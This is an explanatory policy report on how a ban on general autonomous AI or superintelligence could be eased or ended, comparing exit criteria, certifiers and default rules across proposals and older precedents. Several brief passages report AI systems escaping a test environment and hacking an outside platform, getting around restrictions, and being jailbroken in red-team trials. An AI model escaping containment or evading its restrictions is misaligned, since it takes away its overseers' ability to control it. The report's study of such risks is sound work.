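# Institutions and procedures for ending a ban on general autonomous AI

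## What a ban would cover and what ending it involves

Several researchers, campaign groups and legislators have proposed banning AI systems that are both highly general and highly autonomous until people can build them safely. Somebody would have to decide when that condition had been met, which could be a legislature, a regulator, a panel of scientists, a treaty body, or one government acting alone. Nobody has yet made such a decision about AI. Governments have made comparable decisions about other technologies, with mixed results, and those cases provide most of the evidence on how a decision about AI might go.

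### General autonomous AI, tool AI and superintelligence

General autonomous AI is AI that is capable across most domains and pursues goals with little human direction. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the example of a single system in a research hospital that would analyse patient data, read every new medical paper, plan treatments, run clinical trials and draw up the staff rota, all without needing help or oversight. Tool AI, which is narrow or acts only under close human direction, would stay legal under the ban. Aguirre's example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else.

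Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. He writes as an advocate, but his criteria for what to ban are still useful. He scores systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers them dangerous when all three are high. He would regulate systems such as self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and chatbots that only answer questions, which are general but passive. He would ban only systems that score high on all three.

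Aguirre concedes that the boundary of that overlap is imprecise. Greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it act. A company could therefore train a system that the ban allows and later turn it into a banned one without any new training. Some existing systems already show independence that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

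Most published proposals instead use the term superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a level of ability, whereas general autonomous AI is a combination of breadth and independence. A system that did most office jobs unsupervised, as well as a competent professional, would be general autonomous AI without being superintelligent, while a superintelligent system that only answered its users' questions might still count as a tool. In practice, people who worry about superintelligence mostly imagine it acting on its own, so the overlap is large. But a ban on superintelligence alone would not apply until AI became more capable, and it would still allow systems that do most office jobs unsupervised at a professional level.

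### The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a conditional ban is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it.

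Those are exit criteria, conditions set in advance that must hold before anyone eases or ends the ban. Nobody could apply them as written. The text does not name a body to determine whether scientists agree, and it gives no test for agreement. A survey of AI researchers or a report from an expert panel could serve as the test, but the two could easily give different answers. It is also unclear whose opinion counts, since many of the people who know most about these systems work for the companies that want to build them. The phrase "it will be done safely" is also a prediction about how developers will behave. A scientist might believe that a safe method exists but doubt that every developer would use it.

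Even the institute's own pages differ on what AI would be prohibited. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" such tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at three in five of these tasks would meet only the press release's definition. This difference hardly matters in an open letter, but it would decide cases under a statute.

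Public buy-in looks easier to establish because pollsters can measure it, but poll results can be misread. The institute ran a US poll alongside the Statement, and Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used that 5% to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This does not follow, since the 95% would include people with no opinion and people who want only light rules. An exit criterion based on public opinion therefore needs its question, population and threshold fixed beforehand. A US poll would also not be enough to justify ending a worldwide prohibition.

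The Statement also doesn't require anyone to lift the prohibition once its conditions are met. "Not lifted before" makes scientific agreement and public approval necessary, but the ban could stand for decades after both were secured without breaching the text. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reads the proposal more mildly. Hardin quotes him as saying that it is not a ban "in the usual sense" and amounts to a requirement for adequate safety measures. On his reading, a developer could earn permission for a particular system by proving it safe, whereas on a literal reading every developer must wait until the general conditions are met.

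### Who finds the facts and who changes the law

Distinguishing two roles in ending a ban removes much of the vagueness. A certifier formally determines whether an exit criterion is met, and a deciding authority changes the law. One organisation may do both, as a licensing agency often does, or a scientific panel may report to a legislature that is free to ignore its findings.

There is good reason to separate certifying from deciding, because the two jobs call for different kinds of judgment. Engineers can test whether a system resists shutdown, but how small a chance of disaster is acceptable, and who should bear it, are questions of values on which they have no special standing. Nor can they certify public support. Separating the jobs also carries risks, since a certifier without power may have its reports ignored, and a deciding authority without expertise may approve whatever the certifier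 sends it.

The path from a ban in force to a ban eased or ended then has seven steps.

1. Somebody requests a lift. It may be a developer, a government, or the certifier itself on a fixed timetable. The rules on who may ask, and how often, matter more than they seem to, because a developer that loses can otherwise keep asking until it wins.
2. The applicant submits evidence. The usual form is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Aguirre wants developers of the most dangerous systems to offer guarantees, by which he means a number for the probability of a failure and a reason to believe the number.
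3. Specialists assess the evidence and run tests of their own. A regulator that lacks specialists may let the developer's staff make findings on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegated certification.
4. Reviewers with no stake in the result check the assessment. They are there to catch honest mistakes and also capture, which is the steering of a public body's decisions toward the interests of a group it regulates or depends on.
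5. The deciding authority grants the request, refuses it, or grants part of it.
6. Those who object challenge the decision before a court or an appeal body. A refused developer may want this, and so may citizens who think an approval reckless.
7. Somebody monitors what happens next and has the power to reimpose the ban.

Real procedures combine some of these stages and skip others. A treaty body may have no appeal stage, and a state acting alone may go from request to decision in an afternoon.

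The decision in the fifth step may be to relax the ban, meaning to ease it partially, or to terminate it, meaning to end it completely. Aguirre's plan, for example, would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than any developer had used for a model when he wrote in March 2025, and cap the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. Both caps are "adjustable as appropriate". Raising the first cap to 10²⁸ or permitting one hospital to run one system would be a relaxation. Repealing both caps and the related licensing and liability rules would be termination.

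### Two ways to get it wrong

A decision about the ban can be wrong in two ways. It can end or ease the ban while the systems it covers are still unsafe (a wrongful lift), or keep the ban when developers could build those systems safely (wrongful retention).

Lifting the ban wrongly is arguably more dangerous than keeping it wrongly, because a mistaken lift may be impossible to undo. Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, so a level of capability is exceedingly difficult to roll back once it has spread. He adds that a company that has spent a fortune on a system will press to use it, and others will be tempted to steal or leak it. People could also lose control of a system, which is the outcome the ban is meant to prevent, and then they could not recall it.

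This argument is strong for ending the ban and for any step that makes a model's files public, but weaker for small steps. Aguirre himself describes chips that would run a model only while a regulator keeps renewing permission, so the regulator could switch the model off by withholding the next renewal. A regulator could probably revoke a permit tied to such hardware for one system in one data centre. This is not certain, because OpenAI's models got out of a test environment designed to hold them.

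Wrongly keeping the ban means forgoing whatever the banned systems would have delivered in the meantime. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would come later, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks tool AI would supply most of the benefits anyway, and that waiting has an "asymmetric benefit" because almost everyone could still enjoy the technology later if it turns out well, while a rushed failure could be final. The exceptions include people who die of something that an earlier cure would have treated, for whom the delay is also final.

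His argument also depends on the ban holding while everyone waits. Aguirre expects caps on computation to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, so a ban kept for a long time could end through evasion rather than by decision. If only some countries keep the ban, they bear the disadvantages of waiting and get only part of the protection. The asymmetry still holds where the harm would be catastrophic and permanent, but the disadvantages of delay grow with time.

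Whether a ban is wrongly kept or wrongly lifted may depend less on anyone's judgement than on the default rule, which determines what happens if nobody decides. If the ban continues until somebody acts to end it, a deadlocked legislature or a panel that cannot agree will wrongly keep it in place if the systems have become safe. If the ban expires on a set date unless somebody renews it, the same deadlock will wrongly lift it if they have not. The default rule therefore determines which side has to assemble a majority. Deadlock is a realistic possibility. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives.

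The Statement is of the continuing kind. Any licensing law that requires a developer to wait for approval is too, on a smaller scale, because the developer remains barred if the agency does nothing. A law that lets a developer proceed unless the government blocks it has the opposite default.

A ban can also loosen while its default rule appears to keep it in place. A fixed cap on computation, for example, becomes less strict if developers need less computation to reach the same performance. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, which he raises only as a possibility, then after three years developers could achieve under the same cap what would have taken about sixteen times as much computation at the start. Keeping the ban equally strict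 would require regular decisions to tighten it, and without them it would slowly loosen without anyone having approved the change.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No ban on general autonomous AI or superintelligence is in force. Members of the US Congress have proposed bills, but none has become law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligence, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills that would let the government block dangerous models. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI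 and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said that development needs to slow down, which is much less than a ban, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). President Donald Trump told the United Nations that same month that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had urged binding safety measures, and that the United States and China both abstained. The White House has instead made a voluntary agreement with six companies, which is described as nonbinding in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) and gives the companies until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors.

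## What published pause and ban proposals say about ending

Most plans for a ban or a pause describe how it would begin in far more detail than how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that early work naturally concentrated on the restrictions themselves, and adds that some people see the lack of an agreed exit as an obstacle to any treaty. This is plausible, because few governments will give up a valuable technology without knowing for how long.

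### Bans that only repeal would end

Some proposals leave the ending of a ban to a future legislature. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a ban on superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The draft has no expiry date, no review of whether the ban is still needed, and no body with power to exempt a system. Parliament would have to pass another Act to end the ban. The lack of an easier way to end it is probably not an oversight, since the group had help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

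The draft gives no body the job of reviewing a developer's evidence that a system is safe, however strong that evidence is. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to overcome or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This is mainly a test of what a system can do, so a system that never used those capabilities would probably still be illegal. A developer accused of intentionally building one could not defend itself by saying that it meant to produce benefits or that it followed a voluntary safety code. It might still argue that a system with reliable safeguards cannot cause such damage, and a criminal court would then have to settle a technical dispute about AI safety.

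Ministers could soften parts of the scheme without repealing it. The Home Secretary would have to make regulations prescribing precautions that stop developers from materially improving four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. These regulations take effect unless Parliament votes them down, so a government could loosen the precautions without winning a vote. It would first have to give Parliament its evidence that the remaining precautions were adequate and went no further than the threat required. Adding a fifth skill to the list needs a vote of approval, so the draft makes it procedurally easier to weaken the precautions than to extend them to a new danger.

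The draft also puts time limits on some of its lesser powers, but not on the ban. An emergency order against a single company lapses after six months unless the minister reviews it and explains the renewal to Parliament. The minister must also seek a worldwide treaty. The draft lists what that treaty should contain, including ways of inducing reluctant states to join, but includes no provision on ending or review. If Britain joined such a treaty, it could remain bound by it even after Parliament repealed the Act.

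Sobel's bill appears to prohibit the same thing as the draft, since the definition quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* matches ControlAI's almost word for word. The bill has little chance of becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government is instead "exploring" narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

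### A pause that ends when a regulator exists

The American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a ban on superintelligence, with no stated way to end it, and a pause that does have one. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives no date or condition for ending the ban. It defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition would cover most general autonomous AI and some passive systems that only answer questions.

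The pause covers advanced AI development generally and lasts until a new federal regulator is "up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes" that ensure safety. This institutional condition is much easier to check than a scientific consensus, because anyone can see whether a regulator has opened and published rules. It is also easier to meet without improving safety, since a regulator under pressure from industry could publish weak rules within months. A president who disliked the whole scheme might leave the regulator unstaffed, which would prolong the pause.

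The summary does not specify who would certify that the pause can end. The obvious candidate is the department, which would then judge whether its own rules were good enough. An advisory board of AI experts would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice", but the summary does not mention any power for the board to delay or veto anything.

Ending the pause might also permit less than it seems to. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which opposes the bill but quotes its text closely, the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can automate research and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six. Unless the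 end of the pause also lifted this prohibition, many current models would stay illegal until their developers removed those abilities. The jobs that the sponsors give the department include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He would keep that restriction until people have better control of the situation. This criterion is vaguer than the one in his larger bill, which depends on an event people could observe.

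The sponsors present their bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if a system outpaced their safeguards. Under such a pledge, the company decides when the danger has arrived and, presumably, when it has passed, so it would be the applicant, the certifier and the deciding authority.

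### A moratorium that Congress must end by name

An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would instead stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It would ban an input to AI rather than any kind of system, and developers could keep using their existing data centers. Still, it is the most explicit of these texts about how its ban would end.

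Two things would have to happen. Congress would have to enact one or more laws with the contents that the bill lists, and one of those laws would have to terminate the moratorium expressly. The listed contents include:

- federal review and approval of AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity";
- policies that prevent AI from displacing workers and that share AI companies' wealth with the public;
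- guarantees that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and can be rejected by the communities they would affect.

The moratorium continues until Congress expressly ends it, which makes Congress both certifier and deciding authority. Without this requirement, a builder could argue in court that existing laws already did everything on the list, and a judge would end up as the certifier. Congress would end the moratorium as it passes any federal statute, with a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, or with two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

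One Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its statutes, so a future majority could lift the moratorium without enacting anything on the list. The list would still give opponents of lifting the moratorium a written standard to cite, which may help them in a close vote.

The list is a poor test of whether AI is safe, because only the item on product approval bears directly on that question. The bill's findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence, including its conditions of scientific consensus and public buy-in, but neither condition is among the requirements for ending the moratorium. The Energy Secretary would report to Congress every quarter on the data centers' water use, noise, wages and much else, but the reports would not have to cover what the AI models can do. A disagreement over union labour could keep the moratorium in place even if AI became demonstrably safe, and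 a Congress that cared mostly about jobs could lift it after barely examining safety.

The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those on the list, and it sets no end date for this restriction. The US government would therefore have to keep assessing other countries' labour, energy and AI laws after the domestic moratorium ended.

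### Two governments and an adjustable threshold

A national ban does not stop developers in other countries, so several proposals call for a treaty. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a likely cause of human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their agreement would therefore begin with the two countries and try to bring in all others.

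The agreement forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers need approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and neither below 10²². These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum, and Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times that maximum. The agreement also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

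An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body coordinates the restrictions and the checks on compliance. Scher and colleagues want any change to need the consent of only a few parties, so that the agreement stays flexible. This also makes the restrictions easy to loosen once both governments want to. If the two have equal votes, either could block a relaxation under majority rule or unanimity, but together they could grant one that every other country in the coalition opposed. If the Council grew to three members, a simple majority could outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that.

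After the agreement takes effect, the thresholds can be lowered as algorithms improve, but they can also be raised. Raising the upper threshold far enough would in practice end the restriction on training while the treaty stayed formally in force. A safeguard that applied only to termination would not cover such a change.

The proposal's general aim is to halt dangerous development until it can proceed without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Finke identifies three more specific conditions in it: an established consensus that alignment methods for superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) All three require judgement. A certifier would have to decide, for instance, how many experts can dissent before there is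 no consensus, and how much caution is due.

Company leaders have mostly stated conditions for starting a pause rather than for ending one. The findings in the data center bill quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to support a pause or a slowdown if others joined in.

### What earlier treaties offer

Finke surveyed older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria that would void the whole treaty once met. Their provisions on ending mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty's goal has been reached.

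Some arms control treaties run for a fixed term. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a term of 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. Its successor, New START, ran for ten years, was extended once for five years just before it would have lapsed, and has now expired. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have no time limit. An unlimited term makes sense for weapons that the parties never want back, but it is less well suited to a technology they hope to use later.

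Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can terminate it at any time if they all consent, even if it has no exit clause. In an AI agreement with 150 members, one country could therefore block termination indefinitely. Requiring unanimity protects well against lifting the ban while the risk remains, at least if governments consent only when they believe the risk has gone. It also makes it likely that the ban will stay in place after the risk has gone, because a state with no AI industry of its own could withhold its consent until it gets something unrelated in return.

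Finke finds the ozone agreements the most useful precedent. In 1985, governments that were unsure what to restrict signed a convention that mainly committed them to research, and binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for governments to do the research first, so he would apply the AI restrictions at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

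### Finke's tests for an exit criterion

Finke proposes four properties that a good exit criterion should have, and ranks them by how much he expects governments to care about each.

1. **Accuracy.** The criterion should be met when the risks have really been dealt with. This has to hold even though companies will spend heavily to satisfy it, and even if opponents of AI try to stop it from being satisfied.
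2. **Preservation of sovereignty.** Governments should keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the criterion has been met, from evidence that all the parties trust.
4. **Precedent.** Governments will have more confidence in a type of condition that has worked before.

The ranking is a judgement that depends on assumptions about who signs and why. Finke imagines China and the members of NATO agreeing to limit training computation. In this scenario, they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect large economic gains from it. Less frightened governments would give more weight to sovereignty and verifiability, so they would probably choose a criterion that was easy to check over one that tracked the danger closely.

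Finke grades several types of condition for ending a ban on properties including verifiability, precedent and accuracy. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy. Developers who expected the limit to lapse would spend the last months preparing for a rush, and lobbyists could plan their campaigns around the renewal date. A record free of AI-related incidents is also easy to verify. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to keep the ban could stage an incident, and a good record with restricted systems is weak evidence of how unrestricted ones would behave. Finke grades this condition "medium" for accuracy, which seems too high given his own objections to it.

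Finke rates only progress in preparedness "high" for accuracy. By preparedness he means safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI. Governments could appoint a council of experts and relax the limit when it approved, but they would first have to decide what to ask it. They could ask for an overall forecast, such as the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. As written, Finke's test is backwards, because it would end the agreement if the agreement made extinction substantially less likely. He presumably means that the agreement should end once it no longer makes much difference. Even with the test corrected, a government might reject the council's answer because it cared more about unemployment or had a different tolerance for risk.

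The alternative is to ask the council about narrower technical problems. It might draw up a list like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics and relax the limit when researchers had solved them. Candidates include mathematical proofs that a system will not produce harmful output, and a complete account of the internal features that produce a model's answers. A third is resistance to attack. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. When the developers later ran a separate public challenge, several people beat every stage within five days. A system could therefore pass a closed certification test and fail an open one soon after.

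### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke's own recommendation is a five-year agreement that postpones the choice of criterion. During those five years, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the agreement and later to determine whether they had been met. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept them, so the organisation could not impose a standard that governments thought too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could also withdraw earlier, with notice, because of extraordinary events.

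Of these proposals, this one most clearly separates the certifier from the deciding authority. Experts would also have the advantage of writing the criteria after several years of watching how the restrictions affected safety research. But the proposal postpones the hardest part of the problem, which is setting the conditions. Finke's own grading gives this approach no score for accuracy or verifiability, because there are no conditions to grade yet.

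The default rule is a more serious weakness. The agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every condition the organisation proposed, refuse the extension, and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that a designated subset of the parties might be enough to approve the conditions, which would make such obstruction harder. If the limit instead stayed in force until the parties accepted some conditions, the incentive to obstruct would disappear. But governments would be more reluctant to sign, and Finke ranks their freedom to leave second only to accuracy.

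### The case for no ban and the case for no exit

Some critics oppose enacting a ban at all. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called the Sanders-Casar bill "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. These are the losses from wrongful retention, and Castro would count them from the first day of a ban. His argument is strongest against a ban that has no way to end, or whose conditions for ending are unrelated to safety. It is weaker against a short pause, and the benefits he lists do not show that developers could control the systems in question.

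The Trump administration objects to new AI regulators as well as to a pause. In early September, all the members of the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI and favour applying existing rules sector by sector, according to Forkast. Two senior US officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, co-hosted the initiative. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause ends only when a new AI regulator is working. An administration that held to the G20 principles would not create that regulator, so the pause could not end under the bill's terms.

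At the other extreme, some people think that nobody should ever build certain systems. Finke attributes this view to Aguirre, although the computation caps in Aguirre's 2025 plan are adjustable. The best argument for this view is that companies with billions at stake will find ways to meet the wording of any published exit criterion. But leaving out exit criteria does not make a ban permanent, because a legislature can always repeal its own statute and the parties to a treaty can always agree to end it. Such a ban would still end if enough politicians wanted it to, and they would have no agreed standard to meet.

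### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Certifier | Deciding authority and vote | Exit criteria | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's UK draft | None | Parliament, by an ordinary Act | None | Ban continues |
| Sanders and Casar: ban | None named | Congress, by an ordinary statute | None stated | Ban continues |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | None named; probably the new department | The new department, in effect, by issuing rules | Department running, with rules and model reviews | Pause continues |
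| U.S. Senate data center bill | Congress | Congress, by a statute that expressly ends the moratorium | Laws on AI approval, jobs, wealth and data centers | Moratorium continues |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, for compliance | Executive Council, at first the US and China | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Halt continues |
| Finke | New international organisation | The parties, by agreement | For the organisation to propose within five years | Agreement expires |

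## Legislatures and expert agencies as the deciding authority

Most of these proposals give the decision to end a ban to a legislature or an agency, or do not specify who decides. Ordinary legislation can divide that decision between the two in several ways, and three older bans show how such divisions have worked in practice.

### Four designs

The simplest statute bans an activity and gives nobody the power to permit it, so the ban lasts until the legislature repeals it. ControlAI's British draft works this way, as does the Sanders-Casar ban, which *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes as permanent. Under this repeal-only design, the legislature can vote on repeal whenever it chooses, regardless of scientific results.

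A legislature can instead write a test into the statute and let an agency decide when the facts meet it. In the United States, the agency would normally publish a proposed finding, take and answer comments, and issue a final finding that ends the ban without another vote. In this agency-finding design, the agency is both certifier and deciding authority. The legislature keeps control only through the wording of the test and its power to pass another law.

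Under a confirmed finding, the agency applies the test, but the ban stays until the legislature approves the result, so either body can keep the ban in place. Under a sunset clause, the ban expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

### Why Congress cannot confirm a finding cheaply

For about fifty years Congress used the legislative veto, in which a statute gave a decision to an agency but let one or both chambers cancel it by resolution, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had allowed him to remain. The House of Representatives then cancelled that decision, and five others, by a resolution it passed without debate or a recorded vote. The Court held that when Congress acts to change the legal rights of people outside it, both chambers must pass the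 measure and send it to the president. Two weeks later it applied the same rule to vetoes that required both chambers.

Congress therefore could not let an agency lift an AI ban and keep a right to reverse the decision by resolution alone. It could pass a law cancelling the agency's finding, and the Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a fast procedure for cancelling agency rules in this way. But the president could veto that law, and probably would if the agency head who made the finding was an appointee carrying out the president's policy. Nearly all successful uses of the act have come soon after a change of president, against rules left by the previous administration.

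Congress can still confirm an agency's finding if the statute says that the agency's decision has no effect until Congress enacts a joint resolution, which the president signs like any other law. The statute can also include rules for a quick vote. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 did this for a national waste repository. When Nevada objected to the Yucca Mountain site in 2002, the project could continue only if both chambers passed a joint resolution, under rules that prevented opponents in the Senate from delaying it indefinitely. Congress passed the resolution within about three months.

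Britain has no equivalent of *Chadha*, because Parliament can set whatever conditions it likes on the powers it gives to ministers. Under the affirmative resolution procedure, a minister lays draft regulations before Parliament, and they become law only if both Houses approve them. Neither House can amend the draft. The Lords, which can usually only delay a bill, can reject regulations outright. The procedure gives Parliament a binding vote on a specific proposal to lift the ban without requiring a new Act.

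### State bans on nuclear plants

California banned new nuclear plants in 1976, days before its voters rejected a stricter ballot initiative. The ban would end when the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level nuclear waste for good. The commission would then report to the legislature, and either chamber could send the finding back within 100 legislative days. A second favourable finding would stand unless both chambers overturned it by statute. (*Chadha* concerns the federal Constitution's rules for Congress, so it did not strike down this state procedure.)

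California's procedure has never got past its first stage, although it was carefully designed, with an expert certifier, a written test and a legislative check. The commission concluded in 1978 that it could not make the required finding, and it has not made it since. Lifting the ban depends on a federal decision, however safe a new reactor might be, because only the federal government can approve a waste repository. Congress backed Yucca Mountain in 2002, but a later administration abandoned the project before it opened.

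The test was indirect because federal law reserves the regulation of radiation safety to the federal government. The Supreme Court upheld California's ban in 1983 because it accepted that the state was worried about the cost of nuclear plants that might have nowhere to send their waste. An exit criterion can therefore measure what the legislature had the power to regulate, which may differ from the danger that led people to support the ban.

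Illinois copied the idea in 1987 but added a second way to allow construction. Work could start once the director of the state's Environmental Protection Agency made a finding about waste disposal, or once the General Assembly approved a plant by statute. The director never made the finding. In 2023 the legislature voted to end the ban, but Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed the bill, objecting that its loose definition of an advanced reactor would allow large and very expensive plants. Later that year he signed a narrower law allowing reactors of up to 300 megawatts from 2026. In October 2025 the legislature passed a bill removing the restriction on large reactors, which he also signed.

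Other states also dropped or loosened the conditions they had set for allowing new nuclear plants. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016 and West Virginia in 2022, although the country still had no national repository for nuclear waste. In 2017, Kentucky replaced its requirement that a plant have a means of permanent waste disposal with a requirement that it have a plan for storing the waste.

These legislatures changed their minds because they wanted reliable low-carbon electricity and the jobs that come with it. Whether they were wrong to lift the bans depends on what the bans were for. American plants have kept spent fuel in pools and steel casks for decades without a major release, so the lack of a repository may have been a poor reason to forbid reactors. The bans may also have prevented little construction for most of their life, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors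 by the end of the 1970s. But the episode shows that legislatures will repeal or reword a written criterion that stands in the way of something they want, and they could do the same to an AI ban that required proof that alignment was solved before it could be lifted.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child may then carry the donor's mitochondrial DNA, as may the descendants of any daughter.

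British law prohibited placing a genetically altered embryo in a woman. When Parliament revised the law in 2008, it kept the prohibition but allowed ministers to make one exception, for preventing serious mitochondrial disease, if both Houses approved. Parliament decided the purpose of the exception before any clinic was ready to use such a technique, and left the evidence to be considered later.

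The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics, convened a panel of scientists that reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but each time it listed experiments that researchers should do before treating patients. The government also consulted the public and published draft regulations. The Commons approved the final version by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015, with members free to vote by conscience. Three weeks later the Lords voted 280 to 48 against sending the question to a special committee and approved the regulations.

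After those votes, clinics still needed the regulator's permission to begin. The regulator commissioned a fourth review, decided in December 2016 to allow cautious use, and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. It must also approve each patient individually, after checking that she is at high risk of passing on a serious disease. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight children. Doctors found none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the newborns, and levels of 5% to 16% in the other three, well below those that usually cause disease.

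Eight young children are too few to prove the treatment safe, and the traces in three of them show that the reviewers were right to worry that some faulty DNA would carry over. Still, this is the section's best example of a confirmed finding that worked. Scientists assessed the risk, elected politicians decided whether to accept it, and the regulator kept the number of people exposed very small. The process was slow. The vote came more than six years after the enabling power was created and the published results about ten years after that, and some women will have become too old for treatment while they waited.

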